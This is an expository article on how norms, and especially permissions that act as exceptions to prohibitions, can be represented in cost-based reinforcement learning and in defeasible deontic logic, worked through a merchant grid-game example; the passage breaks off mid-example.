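# Permissions and exceptions in cost-based rules for learning agents

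## Rules, permissions and costs for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring in more. Designers who want the agent to keep to a rule usually express the rule as a cost. Every breach subtracts from the agent's total reward or uses up part of an allowance, so the agent learns to avoid breaches. Prohibitions fit this scheme easily, but real bodies of rules also contain permissions, many of which exist only to lift a prohibition in particular circumstances, as in "you may not cut wood, but you may if you have none". Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, prohibition and permission, has ways of handling such permissions, but it is much less clear where they fit in a scheme of costs.

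### The merchant and the decision process

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) studies rules of this sort in a grid game, the Travelling Merchant. A merchant leaves home and crosses a map to a market. On the way it can use the action "extract" to collect wood from trees and ore from rocks, and it earns reward both for collecting items and for unloading them at the market. Bandits attack on some squares, where the merchant can fight, give up its goods, or try to escape (which in this version always fails). Cutting wood is forbidden, but it is permitted when the merchant carries no wood. A merchant that fully uses this permission and otherwise obeys the prohibition takes wood from only one tree.

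Formally the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a function Pr(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The word "Markov" signals that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and its value from a state s is

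V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, π(s_t)) ], with s_0 = s,

the reward that the agent can expect from s onwards if it follows π. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a payment of 100 points ten steps ahead adds only about 35 to the value now. Learning means finding a policy whose value is as high as possible, and the merchant has to do so without knowing Pr, purely from the outcomes of its own moves.

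A state on its own is just an item in a list, so a labelling function L attaches to each state the simple statements that are true in it, which lets rules refer to things like trees and wood. The merchant's labels cover the type of square (at_home, at_tree, at_danger, at_market), what it carries (has_wood, has_ore), whether bandits are attacking (attack) and whether the sun is down (sundown). Many norms concern what an agent does, regardless of the state it ends up in, so Neufeld and colleagues add the chosen action to the labels at each step. A run of the game then produces a trace, which is a sequence of sets such as {at_tree, extract}.

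A smaller map, used for calculations by hand, has one dangerous square, one rock and one tree. On this map, the merchant receives 50 points for each item it extracts and 100 for each item it unloads at the market.

### Costs and budgets

The most common formal setting for safe reinforcement learning keeps the rule in a separate account from the reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the usual definition of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. Alongside R there are one or more cost functions c(s, a), each with a budget d. The agent looks for the highest reward among those policies that satisfy

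J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

A natural cost function for the merchant is 1 when it extracts at a tree and 0 otherwise, so J_c is a discounted count of cuts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two accounts are meant to separate "what we want" from "what must not happen".

The budget binds only on average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works with costs that are never negative, points out that a policy can respect its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Leaving discounting aside, a merchant with a budget of one half could cut down a tree in every second run and stay within it. A budget of zero does exclude cutting, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the merchant practically never incurs one.

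In practice the two accounts often merge again. A common way to solve a CMDP is to give each cost a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and let the agent maximise a penalised reward,

r_λ(s, a) = r(s, a) − Σ λ_i c_i(s, a).

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ_i as the "price" of violating constraint i. The algorithm raises λ_i while the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent is under budget. Other methods have no budget, and the designer sets λ_i by hand. In both cases, the learner optimizes a single sum in which rule violations are subtracted.

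### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Deontic logic writes Oa for "a is obligatory", Fa for "a is forbidden" and Pa for "a is permitted". In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces back to medieval authors, any one of these notions can define the other two. An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory. Most rules in law or daily life have a condition, which is written after a bar. F(a|b) means "a is forbidden when b", and O(a|b) means "a is obligatory when b". The notation is modeled on conditional probability. Logicians use it because a puzzle that Chisholm published in 1963 convinced nearly all of them that an O combined with the ordinary "if ... then" of propositional logic cannot express what someone ought to do after failing in a duty.

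With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the merchant's two norms are

F(extract|at_tree)

P(extract|at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood).

An act is weakly permitted when no norm in force forbids it, and strongly permitted when some norm expressly permits it, as P(a|b) does for a under condition b. How the two are related has long been debated, but only the strong sense matters for the merchant, because somebody has to issue the permission before it can make a difference. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) notes that strong permissions in law typically state exceptions, such as a permission to use private data despite a general prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues admit only this kind of permission, and they remark that the Mimamsa school of Sanskrit philosophy did the same.

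### How a norm becomes a charge

The idea of reducing a norm to the consequences of breaking it is older than reinforcement learning. In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define the deontic notions by means of necessity and a sanction. Smiley, in *Relative necessity* (online 2014), sums up the proposal: a forbidden act is one whose commission entails the sanction, and an obligatory act one whose omission does. Let s stand for "the sanction has been invoked" and □ for "necessarily". Then

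Op means □(¬p → s), and Fp means □(p → s).

If "permitted" means "not forbidden", then Pp is equivalent to ¬□(p → s), which says that it is possible to do p without incurring the sanction. Prohibition and obligation each correspond to a guaranteed sanction, while permission corresponds to the lack of a guarantee. This is only weak permission, because nothing in the definition represents a norm that somebody has expressly issued.

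A well-known philosophical difficulty with Anderson's reduction is that its definition of obligation looks circular if s only means "some norm has been violated", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A designer of learning agents can ignore this difficulty, because the sanction is a number subtracted from the reward. The designer doesn't need to claim that obligation consists in that number, but does need a precise test for when to subtract it.

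The usual tool is linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a language for describing finite sequences of events. It adds operators to ordinary propositional logic, such as "always" (□ again, now ranging over the steps of a trace), "eventually" (♢) and "until" (U). A formula is true or false of a whole trace. For example, "Always, if at_tree then not extract" is true of exactly those traces in which the merchant cuts nothing.

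That formula describes compliant runs, but it is not the norm itself. When somebody breaks a prohibition, the formula is false of that run but the prohibition remains in force. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, complained that researchers had neglected whether temporal logic can represent obligations and prohibitions in a conceptually sound way. He illustrated the problem with a new paradox built from obligations, permissions and duties arising from violations. Neufeld and colleagues accept the criticism. Their formulas only mark the conditions under which a breach occurs, and the normative force comes from the penalty for the breach.

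To obtain a violation specification, a formula that becomes true exactly when a norm is broken, they negate the description of compliance:

¬□(at_tree → ¬extract), which is equivalent to ♢(at_tree ∧ extract).

This formula means that the merchant is eventually at a tree and extracts. For any obligation O(a|b) with no deadline, the violation specification is ♢(b ∧ ¬a). The same method handles deadlines with a longer formula. If the merchant must reach the market before sunset once it has set out from home, the violation is ♢(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)).

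A deterministic finite automaton can detect the step at which an agent violates a rule. It has finitely many states, one initial and some final. It reads a trace one step at a time, and each transition between states has a guard, the condition under which the automaton takes it. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that ends in a final state on exactly the traces that make the formula true. The automaton for ♢(at_tree ∧ extract) needs two states. It stays in the initial state until a step satisfies the guard at_tree ∧ extract, then moves to the final state, and the merchant incurs the cost.

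Left alone, the automaton would remain there for the rest of the run, since what has eventually happened stays true, and the charges would continue after the offence was over. Neufeld and colleagues therefore send it back to the initial state after each breach, so that one cut costs one charge and a second cut costs another. They call a set of violation specifications with their penalties a normative restraining bolt (NRB), after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The learner works on the decision process and the automata together. In the version that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), its reward at each step is

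R(s, a) − Σ r_i · v_i,

where v_i is 1 if the step violates norm i and 0 if it does not, and r_i is the penalty for that norm.

### Why charge for breaches, and how much

A learning agent can also be rewarded for compliance. The original restraining bolt, described in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), gives the agent extra reward whenever its trace satisfies a desirable formula. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with conditional norms and found that their agents got stuck in cycles. For example, a merchant that is nowhere near a tree trivially complies with a rule against cutting wood, so it collects the bonus at every step and gains by prolonging the game.

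The problem can be severe on the small map, where Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies that start from the dangerous square. The merchant can take only the ore to market, take both the ore and the wood, or stay among the bandits through fifteen futile attempts to escape and then lose 50 points. With γ = 0.9, their formulas give the following values, where r is the size of the bonus or charge. The last column replaces their bonus with a charge for each cut.

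| Policy | Task reward alone | With a bonus r for every compliant step | With a charge r for every breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore only | 75.4 | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Ore and wood | 143.0 | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

The bonus r must exceed 103.14 to deter cutting, but it must be below 59.99 for the lawful trip with only the ore to be worth more than staying with the bandits, so no bonus achieves both. A charge has no such upper limit, and any charge above 103.14 results in the merchant that the prohibition is meant to produce, which sells its ore and leaves the tree alone.

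Anderson's sanction, unlike this charge, has no size. A charge of 90, which is less than 103.14, would still be a genuine sanction, but the merchant would cut the tree and pay it.

### The permission in the sum

The calculation so far includes only the prohibition. On the small map, the merchant reaches the tree carrying ore and no wood, so P(extract|at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood) permits it to cut the tree, which would add about 68 points of discounted value. The automaton for the prohibition applies the charge anyway, because its guard checks only at_tree and extract. If the charge is above 103.14, the merchant walks past the tree and forgoes a permitted gain. On a larger map with two trees, a merchant that cuts at both is charged for both cuts, although the rules forbid only one of them.

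The method used for the prohibition does not work for a permission. It starts from a description of compliance and negates it, but no run fails to comply with a permission. If the merchant cuts its one load of wood, it has used the permission, and if it leaves the tree standing, the permission goes unused. Yet the permission has to change the merchant's total cost, which leaves the question of what can represent it in the sum when there is no violation to assign a cost to.

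## Weak and strong permission

The merchant is free to dig ore out of a rock because no norm in the game forbids it. A prohibition does cover cutting a tree with no wood in the pack, so somebody has to lift it before the merchant may do that. In ordinary English we call both acts "permitted", and for a long time most deontic logicians used one concept for both.

Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of deontic logic, called it a serious error to equate permission with the absence of a prohibition in "The Analysis of Norms", the fifth chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963). He argued that nobody can list every possible act. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change (nobody could get drunk before people had discovered how to make alcohol). A lawgiver may then consider whether to order, allow or forbid them, but there will always be many acts that a given lawgiver never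 considers. Von Wright calls the acts that the lawgiver has dealt with "subject to norm". An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden, and strongly permitted if it is also subject to norm. A lawgiver can strongly permit an act without being aware of it, since a permission can follow logically from other norms.

Under this definition, a strongly permitted act is never forbidden. The definition does not fit the merchant's case, in which one norm expressly permits an act that another forbids. The wider sense introduced earlier requires only an express permission and leaves open which norm prevails.

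Von Wright thinks the older view gets no support from the legal principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law", even though it seems to say that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted. The principle may limit the authority's right to punish, in which case it isn't about the subject's freedom to act. Or it may be a norm that permits everything not otherwise forbidden. A lawgiver can include such a norm or leave it out, so it can't be part of what "permitted" means. The reverse principle, that everything not permitted is forbidden, causes a problem when a code permits neither doing a thing nor leaving it undone, because both would then be forbidden, whereas a code can permit both without contradiction.

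### What a lawgiver has to do to permit something

Alchourrón and Bulygin (1981), in *The Expressive Conception of Norms*, ask how a lawgiver who has forbidden something can later permit it. On the expressive conception, a command and an assertion can have the same content, and the command is a norm because of how someone uses that content. Most expressivists recognise only commands as norms. The rival "hyletic" conception treats norms as abstract entities whose meaning is itself prescriptive, and it accepts both mandatory and permissive norms.

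Their example is Rex, an absolute monarch borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Let A be the set of propositions that Rex has commanded, and Cn(A) the set of everything that follows logically from them. Then

p is obligatory in A when p is in Cn(A),

p is prohibited in A when ¬p is in Cn(A),

p is permitted in A when ¬p is not in Cn(A).

This is weak permission, and Rex creates it by doing nothing. But suppose he has prohibited p and changes his mind. Further commands can only add to the system, so they cannot remove the prohibition. If he commands p, the system contains both p and ¬p, and his subjects are both obliged to do p and prohibited from doing it. Rex needs a way to subtract from the system, and Alchourrón and Bulygin conclude that expressivists must accept a second kind of normative act besides commanding, which they call rejection. They compare it to agnosticism. An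 atheist asserts that God does not exist, whereas an agnostic only declines to assert that God exists. In the same way, Rex can reject a prohibition without commanding the opposite. When the rejection removes the prohibition from the system, he has derogated it.

In the merchant example, rejection alone would also remove the ban on cutting a second tree. Suppose Rex's only command is "if at a tree, do not extract", and he now rejects "if at a tree with no wood, do not extract". The general command implies the rejected proposition, and Alchourrón and Bulygin count everything that implies a rejected proposition as implicitly rejected. They also require the lawgiver to remove as little as possible from what he has explicitly commanded, but Rex has only one command, so he must remove all of it. To arrive at the merchant's actual rules, he must then issue a narrower command, "if at a tree with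 wood, do not extract".

In a larger code, the outcome may not be determinate. If a rejected proposition follows from two commands together but from neither alone, dropping either one is enough, and there may be no reason to choose one over the other. Removing a whole norm is therefore simple only in the easiest cases, and making an exception to a norm that otherwise stays in force requires more than a method for removing norms.

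### Three permissions from one code

In 2003, Makinson and van der Torre analyzed permission using input/output logic, which treats a conditional norm as a pair of a condition and what the norm requires under it. They distinguished negative permission, which needs only a list of obligations and prohibitions, from static and dynamic permission, which also need a list of permissive norms (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023).

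G is the list of obligations and prohibitions, and P is the list of express permissions. The logic derives further obligations from G. In particular, whatever is obligatory under a condition b is also obligatory under any stricter condition b ∧ c. The three notions are defined as follows.

- An act x is negatively permitted under a when nobody can derive F(x|a) from G. This is weak permission again.
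- It is statically permitted under a when O(x|a) follows from G together with at most one member of P, treated for the purposes of the calculation as an obligation. The limit of one is there because permission to do each of two things need not be permission to do both.
- It is dynamically permitted under a when adding F(x|a) to G would forbid something that the code statically permits.

Static permission is meant to help citizens and officials judge a particular act under the present norms, while dynamic permission is meant to help legislators determine what the code still allows them to forbid.

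Weak and strong permission can differ even in a code with a single norm. Suppose the code contains no prohibitions and one permission, P(extract|at_rock ∧ ¬has_ore), which allows the merchant to take ore at a rock if it has none.

| Act and condition | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting, when bandits attack | yes | no | no |
| Extracting, at a rock with no ore in the pack | yes | yes | yes |
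| Extracting, at a rock | yes | no | yes |

The code has no norm about fighting, so fighting is only negatively permitted, and a legislator could forbid it without contradicting the code. In the last row, an official who knows only that the merchant is at a rock cannot infer that the code expressly permits extraction, because the permission has a further condition. Yet the legislator cannot forbid all extraction at rocks, since that ban would also cover a merchant with no ore, whom the code expressly permits to extract.

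Adding the merchant's two norms about wood creates a conflict. The prohibition F(extract|at_tree) also holds under the stricter condition at_tree ∧ ¬has_wood, so cutting the first tree is both statically permitted and forbidden. Nothing in the three definitions gives the permission priority. The conflict also breaks the test for dynamic permission, which checks for a prohibition on something the code statically permits. The code already contains one, whatever the legislator adds, so every act passes, including fighting the bandits.

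Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) addresses this kind of explosion by giving express permissions priority over obligations. Where the two conflict, his method contracts the obligations. Contraction is an operation from the theory of belief change that removes enough from a set of beliefs that an unwanted conclusion no longer follows. This brings the input/output approach back to Rex's problem of subtraction, with a more refined tool. Defeasible deontic logic instead keeps both norms and lets the permission block the prohibition where they conflict.

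### What an express permission adds

Derogation is the most familiar function of a strong permission, and for a single code at a single moment there is a way to do without it. Compare two ways of writing the merchant's rules. One keeps the general prohibition and the permission as they stand, on the understanding that the permission prevails. The other is a single narrow prohibition,

F(extract|at_tree ∧ has_wood).

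They forbid exactly the same acts. No possible run of the game is lawful under one and unlawful under the other.

Weak and strong permission have different effects when somebody adds a rule. Suppose the owner of the land issues a general ban on extraction, F(extract). If the code contains only the narrow prohibition, it has no norm about the first tree, so the ban covers that tree without contradicting anything. If the code contains the express permission, the ban conflicts with it, and somebody has to decide which takes precedence.

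The permission doesn't automatically survive the owner's later ban. Alchourrón and Bulygin describe three rules of preference that lawyers use, mostly without stating them, when one act promulgates a norm and another rejects the same content. An act by a higher authority prevails over one by a lower authority, a later act prevails over an earlier one by an equal authority, and an act with less general content prevails over one with more general content. The second rule favours the ban because it is later, but the third favours the permission because it is more specific. Under a traditional legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one, so the permission would prevail. Alchourrón and Bulygin warn against mistaking such preferences for rules of logic, and a code could adopt the opposite policy. Still, a permission can withstand a later ban only if somebody has issued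 it, so the merchant cannot rely on a mere gap in the code.

The effect of rejecting a prohibition in advance is clearer when one authority outranks the other. Suppose that the owner has permitted merchants without wood to cut a tree, and that her steward then forbids all cutting. The owner outranks the steward, so his ban doesn't apply to a merchant's first tree, even though it came later. If she had issued no norm on the matter, his ban would have applied to that tree too. Alchourrón and Bulygin explain constitutional rights in a similar way. A constitution rejects certain norms before any legislature has enacted them, and if a legislature later enacts one, the courts can declare it unconstitutional and keep it out of the legal system.

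Boella and van der Torre built this kind of ranking into the formal models, and Olszewski and colleagues credit them with introducing permission as an exception within an explicitly hierarchical normative system. The hierarchy explains why a lawgiver would explicitly permit an action that nobody has prohibited. A supreme lawgiver who is the only source of norms can leave the action free by not prohibiting it, but if subordinates also make norms, the lawgiver has to permit the action explicitly to stop them from prohibiting it.

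### Are permissions only exceptions?

Not everybody accepts that permissions are norms in their own right. In a section of *Directives and Norms* (1968), the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross disputes von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Ross has a good case. If no norm forbids whistling and the lawgiver announces that merchants may whistle, the announcement gives them no guidance, because they were already free to whistle or not. If whistling had been prohibited, the announcement would have changed something, but the lawgiver could have achieved the same result by narrowing the prohibition. On this view, a permissive norm is a convenient way of drafting a prohibition with an exception, and a complete list of prohibitions and obligations would leave nothing out.

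In *Sin permiso*, Monti (2013) reviews Ross's arguments and Alchourrón and Bulygin's replies, and finds the replies unsatisfactory. He concludes that, unless someone offers further reasons, legal theory should give up the concept of a permissive norm, and with it the distinction between weak and strong permission.

The Mimamsa school of Sanskrit philosophy, which developed its theory of norms by interpreting the commands of the Vedas, also recognises permissions only as exceptions, but it does not regard them as redundant. According to Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025), in *Mīmāṃsā on 'better-not' Permissions*, Mimamsa thinkers deny that the deontic concepts can define one another. For them, a permission is always an exception to a prohibition or to a negative obligation, and it is called "better-not" because the permitted act is always less desirable than refraining. Rewriting such a permission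 as a narrower prohibition would lose the information that refraining is better. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore include preferences in their logic for the school, which compare acts with other things being equal.

Neufeld and colleagues agree with the school that a permission must be an exception to a prohibition, but they leave out the "better-not" part of its view. Their merchant earns as much for a permitted load of wood as for a load of ore, and its reward does not favor leaving the first tree alone. The restriction to exceptions suits their problem because a permission that lifts no prohibition would not change the merchant's costs.

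The reply to Ross comes from permissions issued where no prohibition yet exists. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* points out that these permissions are still useful, since they can stop future prohibitions from holding in general or from applying in specific contexts. The proposal to narrow the prohibition instead does not work here, because there is no prohibition yet to narrow. For example, the steward may forbid whistling next week if it is merely unregulated, but not if the owner has permitted it.

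Ross's side could also answer this by saying that the owner has really prohibited the steward from forbidding whistling. Von Wright comes close to conceding something similar. He distinguishes several strengths of strong permission. In a toleration, the authority only undertakes not to interfere. In what he calls a right, it also forbids others to hinder the holder, and in a claim it commands others to enable the holder to act. For example, a constitutional "right to work" is empty for a man whom no employer has a job for, unless somebody has a duty to find him one. These additions are prohibitions and commands, so anything peculiar to permission must lie in the toleration. Von Wright suggests that a toleration may be a promise not to interfere, and he is willing to define a promise by what the authority must not do. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) returns to whether permission is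 reducible and whether a bare "may" is enough for a full permission between people.

If the reduction succeeds, it shows that a permission can be translated into duties on the authorities, but it does not establish the more striking claim that the permission adds nothing. The owner's act leaves the whistling merchant no freer than he was yesterday, but it reduces the steward's power. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that the choice between the expressive and the hyletic conception was closer to a matter of philosophical style than of truth. It seems right to take the same view of whether the owner's act creates a "permissive norm" or a limit on the steward's competence.

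Ross's description is adequate for the merchant example as Neufeld and colleagues present it, because one designer fixes both norms before training starts, there is no steward, and the permission matters only as an exception. A designer who expects to add rules later, or let others add them, has a reason to keep the permission as a separate item, since the narrow prohibition leaves no record that anyone meant the first tree to be available.

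### Weak permission in court

Weak permission requires no norm, only the absence of a prohibition, but establishing that absence can take work. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives an example with two rules for a park: vehicles must not enter, and in an emergency they must. If both rules apply and neither outranks the other, a cautious reasoner derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, even though the code contains rules about vehicles.

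Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Logical Framework for Weak Permissions in Criminal Procedure* (2024), study the same problem in criminal trials. They argue that when neither the criminal code nor any precedent clearly settles whether an act is allowed, the judge must determine whether it is weakly permitted. They model the trial as a dialogue in which prosecution and defence take turns presenting arguments. Both sides know the undisputed facts, but each also has private rules that the other learns only when they are used. The prosecution has to establish that the defendant did something and that the law prohibits it.

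A party can win or lose depending on which arguments it reveals. In their example, the prosecution has two arguments that the defendant did b. One reaches that conclusion directly from an agreed fact. The other first establishes c, which the defence needs as a premise for its own argument that the defendant did not do b. The prosecution wins if it uses only the direct argument, but loses if it uses the one through c, or both, because either choice gives the defence its missing premise.

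Governatori and Rotolo first propose that the acts in the charge are weakly permitted if the defence succeeds. Their own example suggests that this is too broad. The defence in that example defeats the claim that the defendant did b, but it does not answer the argument that b is prohibited. Acquitting someone because he may not have done b does not establish that b is lawful. Their formal definition avoids this problem by making an act weakly permitted when, at the end of the dialogue, the prohibition itself demonstrably cannot be proved.

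The definition also makes weak permission depend on the standard of proof. A prohibition may be proved on the preponderance of the evidence but not beyond reasonable doubt, so the stricter standard can leave more acts weakly permitted. At very low standards, such as a scintilla of evidence, the notion breaks down, because a court could find enough support both for an obligation to do something and for an obligation not to do it.

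## How defeasible deontic logic lets a permission override a prohibition

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) is a rule-based logic in which a conclusion stands unless an opposing rule defeats it. The merchant's prohibition and permission stay separate rules, and a reasoner uses the facts of each situation to determine which prevails. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Olivieri, Rotolo and Scannapieco, builds a version of DDL around permission and provides the definitions needed for the merchant example.

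### The parts of a theory

A theory in DDL consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation. Facts are undisputed statements, such as at_tree. Rules lead from premises to a conclusion. The conclusion is a literal, which is a simple statement or its negation. Each premise is either a literal or a deontic statement, such as "extracting is permitted". The superiority relation, written >, determines which of two rules wins when both apply and their conclusions contradict.

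There are three kinds of rule.

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses strict rules for definitions, such as "turning right counts as proceeding".
- A defeasible rule (⇒) supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. A subscript shows whether the conclusion is an obligation (⇒_O) or a permission (⇒_P).
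- A defeater (⇝) can block an opposite conclusion but cannot establish one of its own.

To keep their definitions short, Governatori and colleagues leave out strict rules, and the merchant does not need any. With the prohibition written as an obligation to refrain, the merchant's norms become

r1: at_tree ⇒_O ¬extract

r2: at_tree, ¬has_wood ⇒_P extract

r2 > r1.

These two rules conflict because one ends in ¬extract and the other in extract. If a code uses different words for the same act, someone has to add a rule linking them. In Neufeld's example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right there if it is safe. Without a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, nothing marks the permission as an exception to the prohibition.

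Even with a link, the result can be awkward. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (2019), discuss a ban on camping at any time together with a permission for "camping on Tuesday". They treat the step from the general ban to a ban on Tuesday camping as a defeasible rule, which the permission defeats. But the general obligation not to camp remains, and camping on Tuesday still violates it. It is safer to name the same act in both norms and put the difference in the condition, as r2 does.

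### What it takes to prove an obligation

A rule is applicable when all its premises hold. Factual premises must be among the facts, and deontic premises need a proof of their own. A rule is discarded when at least one premise demonstrably fails. Leaving aside obligations and permissions that are themselves given as facts, a reasoner can prove that q is obligatory under two conditions:

1. Some applicable obligation rule has q as its conclusion.
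2. Every rule for ¬q is either discarded or beaten. An applicable rule of any kind for q can beat an obligation rule if it is superior to it. Only a superior obligation rule can beat a permissive rule or a defeater.

The tag for a conclusion proved in this way is +∂_O q. A defeater can never provide the support that the first condition requires. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) makes the same restriction in a similar condition for defeasible logic without deontic operators. There, defeaters may attack a conclusion or counter an attack on it, but something else has to support it.

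To prove a permission, +∂_P q, some applicable permissive rule must support q, and every obligation rule for ¬q must be either discarded or inferior to some applicable rule for q. Permissive rules never oppose each other, since a merchant may be permitted both to cut a tree and to leave it.

The tags −∂_O q and −∂_P q mean that a reasoner has shown that q cannot be proved as an obligation or as a permission, respectively. This is stronger than not having found a proof. The condition for a minus tag negates the plus condition step by step, so "some rule succeeds" becomes "every rule fails", and the reasoner must demonstrate each failure. Suppose a theory's only rule is "if extracting is forbidden, then extracting is forbidden". The reasoner can apply this rule only after proving that extracting is forbidden, and can discard it only after showing that this cannot be proved. It therefore can't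 derive either the plus or the minus tag for the prohibition.

Governatori and colleagues prove that if the superiority relation has no cycles and the facts are consistent, no conclusion can receive both a plus and a minus tag of the same kind, and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. They also prove that whenever an act is expressly permitted, the prohibition on it is refuted.

### The merchant with and without wood

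Suppose the merchant reaches a tree with no wood in its pack. The facts are at_tree and ¬has_wood.

1. Both premises of r2 are facts, so r2 is applicable and supports a permission to extract.
2. The only obligation rule on the other side is r1, which is also applicable.
3. Since r2 > r1, the permission goes through: +∂_P extract.
4. The prohibition fails, because r2 opposes it and no obligation rule is superior to r2: −∂_O ¬extract.

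After cutting, the merchant reaches a second tree. The facts are now at_tree and has_wood.

1. r1 is applicable and supports the prohibition.
2. The only rule on the other side, r2, is discarded, because ¬has_wood is not among the facts.
3. Nothing else opposes r1, so extracting is forbidden: +∂_O ¬extract.
4. No other rule could support a permission to extract: −∂_P extract.

If the merchant cuts the second tree anyway, the theory contains both an obligation not to extract and the fact that the merchant extracts. DDL treats this as a violation, not a contradiction.

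| Conclusion | Tree, no wood | Tree, with wood | Rock, no wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting is forbidden | refuted | proved | refuted |
| Extracting is expressly permitted | proved | refuted | refuted |
| Refraining is expressly permitted | refuted | refuted | refuted |

In the last row, the merchant with wood must refrain but has no express permission to do so. This looks odd, but Governatori and colleagues accept it because only an explicit permissive norm can produce a strong permission in their logic. Refraining is still weakly permitted, as anything obligatory is.

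The proof also requires ¬has_wood to be in the list of facts. If the list contains nothing about wood, the logic discards r2 and the merchant is not allowed to cut. A program that passes the merchant's labels to the logic therefore has to add ¬has_wood whenever the label has_wood is missing.

### Three concepts of permission

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* distinguishes three ways an act can be permitted. The weakest is the failure of a prohibition, so q is weakly permitted when −∂_O ¬q holds, meaning that ¬q provably cannot be derived as an obligation. The merchant at the rock has only this kind of permission. A weak permission cannot satisfy the premise "q is permitted", which requires an express permission, but a rule can instead use the premise that ¬q is not obligatory. Governatori and colleagues add that anyone who finds this too restrictive can let either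 kind of permission satisfy the premise "q is permitted".

Laws sometimes have to distinguish strong permission from weak permission. Governatori and Mullins imagine a tax code under which anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year owes Italian tax on their worldwide income. A second section exempts citizens of treaty countries who keep their fiscal residence there. Under a third, people who are exempt for any other reason and choose not to pay must declare where they do pay. A treaty citizen is strongly permitted not to pay, while someone who stays for only a month is weakly permitted not to, and only the person with the weak permission has a duty to declare.

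Another way to permit an act is with a defeater. One might instead try to write the exception as an obligation, but this goes wrong, as Governatori and colleagues show with a sign that allows U-turns at a traffic light. If the sign creates an obligation that outranks the general ban, drivers who see it must turn round. A defeater blocks the ban and requires nothing. For the merchant it would be

d2: at_tree, ¬has_wood ⇝ extract.

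The remaining possibility is a permissive rule such as r2, which blocks the prohibition and can also yield a permission as a conclusion. The difference matters when another rule depends on that permission. Suppose a forester must let merchants through if they are permitted to cut:

Pextract ⇒_O let_through.

With r2, the merchant without wood is expressly permitted to cut and has a right against the forester, who must let it through. If d2 replaces r2, cutting is still not forbidden, but the theory no longer yields a permission, and the forester has no duty to let the merchant through.

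How much this difference matters depends on the definitions. Governatori and colleagues also offer a variant in which defeaters produce express permissions. There, the forester has the duty under d2 too, and the main remaining difference is that only permissive rules can contain ordered lists of permissions. Neufeld writes strong permissions as defeaters, which is enough for a program that only needs to determine whether an action is forbidden.

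### Exceptions to exceptions

Suppose nobody may cut a tree in which birds are nesting, whatever the merchant is carrying:

r3: at_tree, nesting ⇒_O ¬extract, with r3 > r2.

The merchant arrives at such a tree without wood. All three rules apply, and r2 still beats r1, but r3 beats r2 and nothing beats r3. The prohibition is back, and the permission fails. Now add an exception for freezing weather:

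r4: at_tree, frost ⇒_P extract, with r4 > r3.

In a frost, the merchant without wood may cut again. No single permissive rule beats both prohibitions, but r2 beats r1 and r4 beats r3, which is enough because each prohibition only has to be beaten by some permissive rule. r2 still beats r1 even though r3 is superior to r2.

If the same merchant does have wood, r2 does not apply and no rule beats r1, so the permission fails. The superiority relation contains only stated pairs, so r4 > r1 does not follow from r4 > r3, r3 > r2 and r2 > r1. The prohibition fails too, because r4 opposes it and no prohibition outranks r4. Cutting is therefore neither forbidden nor expressly permitted, which is probably not what the drafter intended. The drafter can add r4 > r1 to extend the frost permission to merchants with wood, or add ¬has_wood to r4's premises to restrict it to merchants without wood.

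### Penalties and ordered permissions

DDL can also state what follows from a breach. The expression a ⊗ b in the conclusion of a rule means that a is obligatory and that, if a is violated, b becomes obligatory. Governatori and colleagues illustrate it with Australia's consumer credit law of 2009, which forbids credit activity without a licence on pain of a civil penalty of 2,000 units. They write the prohibition and its exception as

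⇒_O ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits

CreditLicence ⇒_P CreditActivity,

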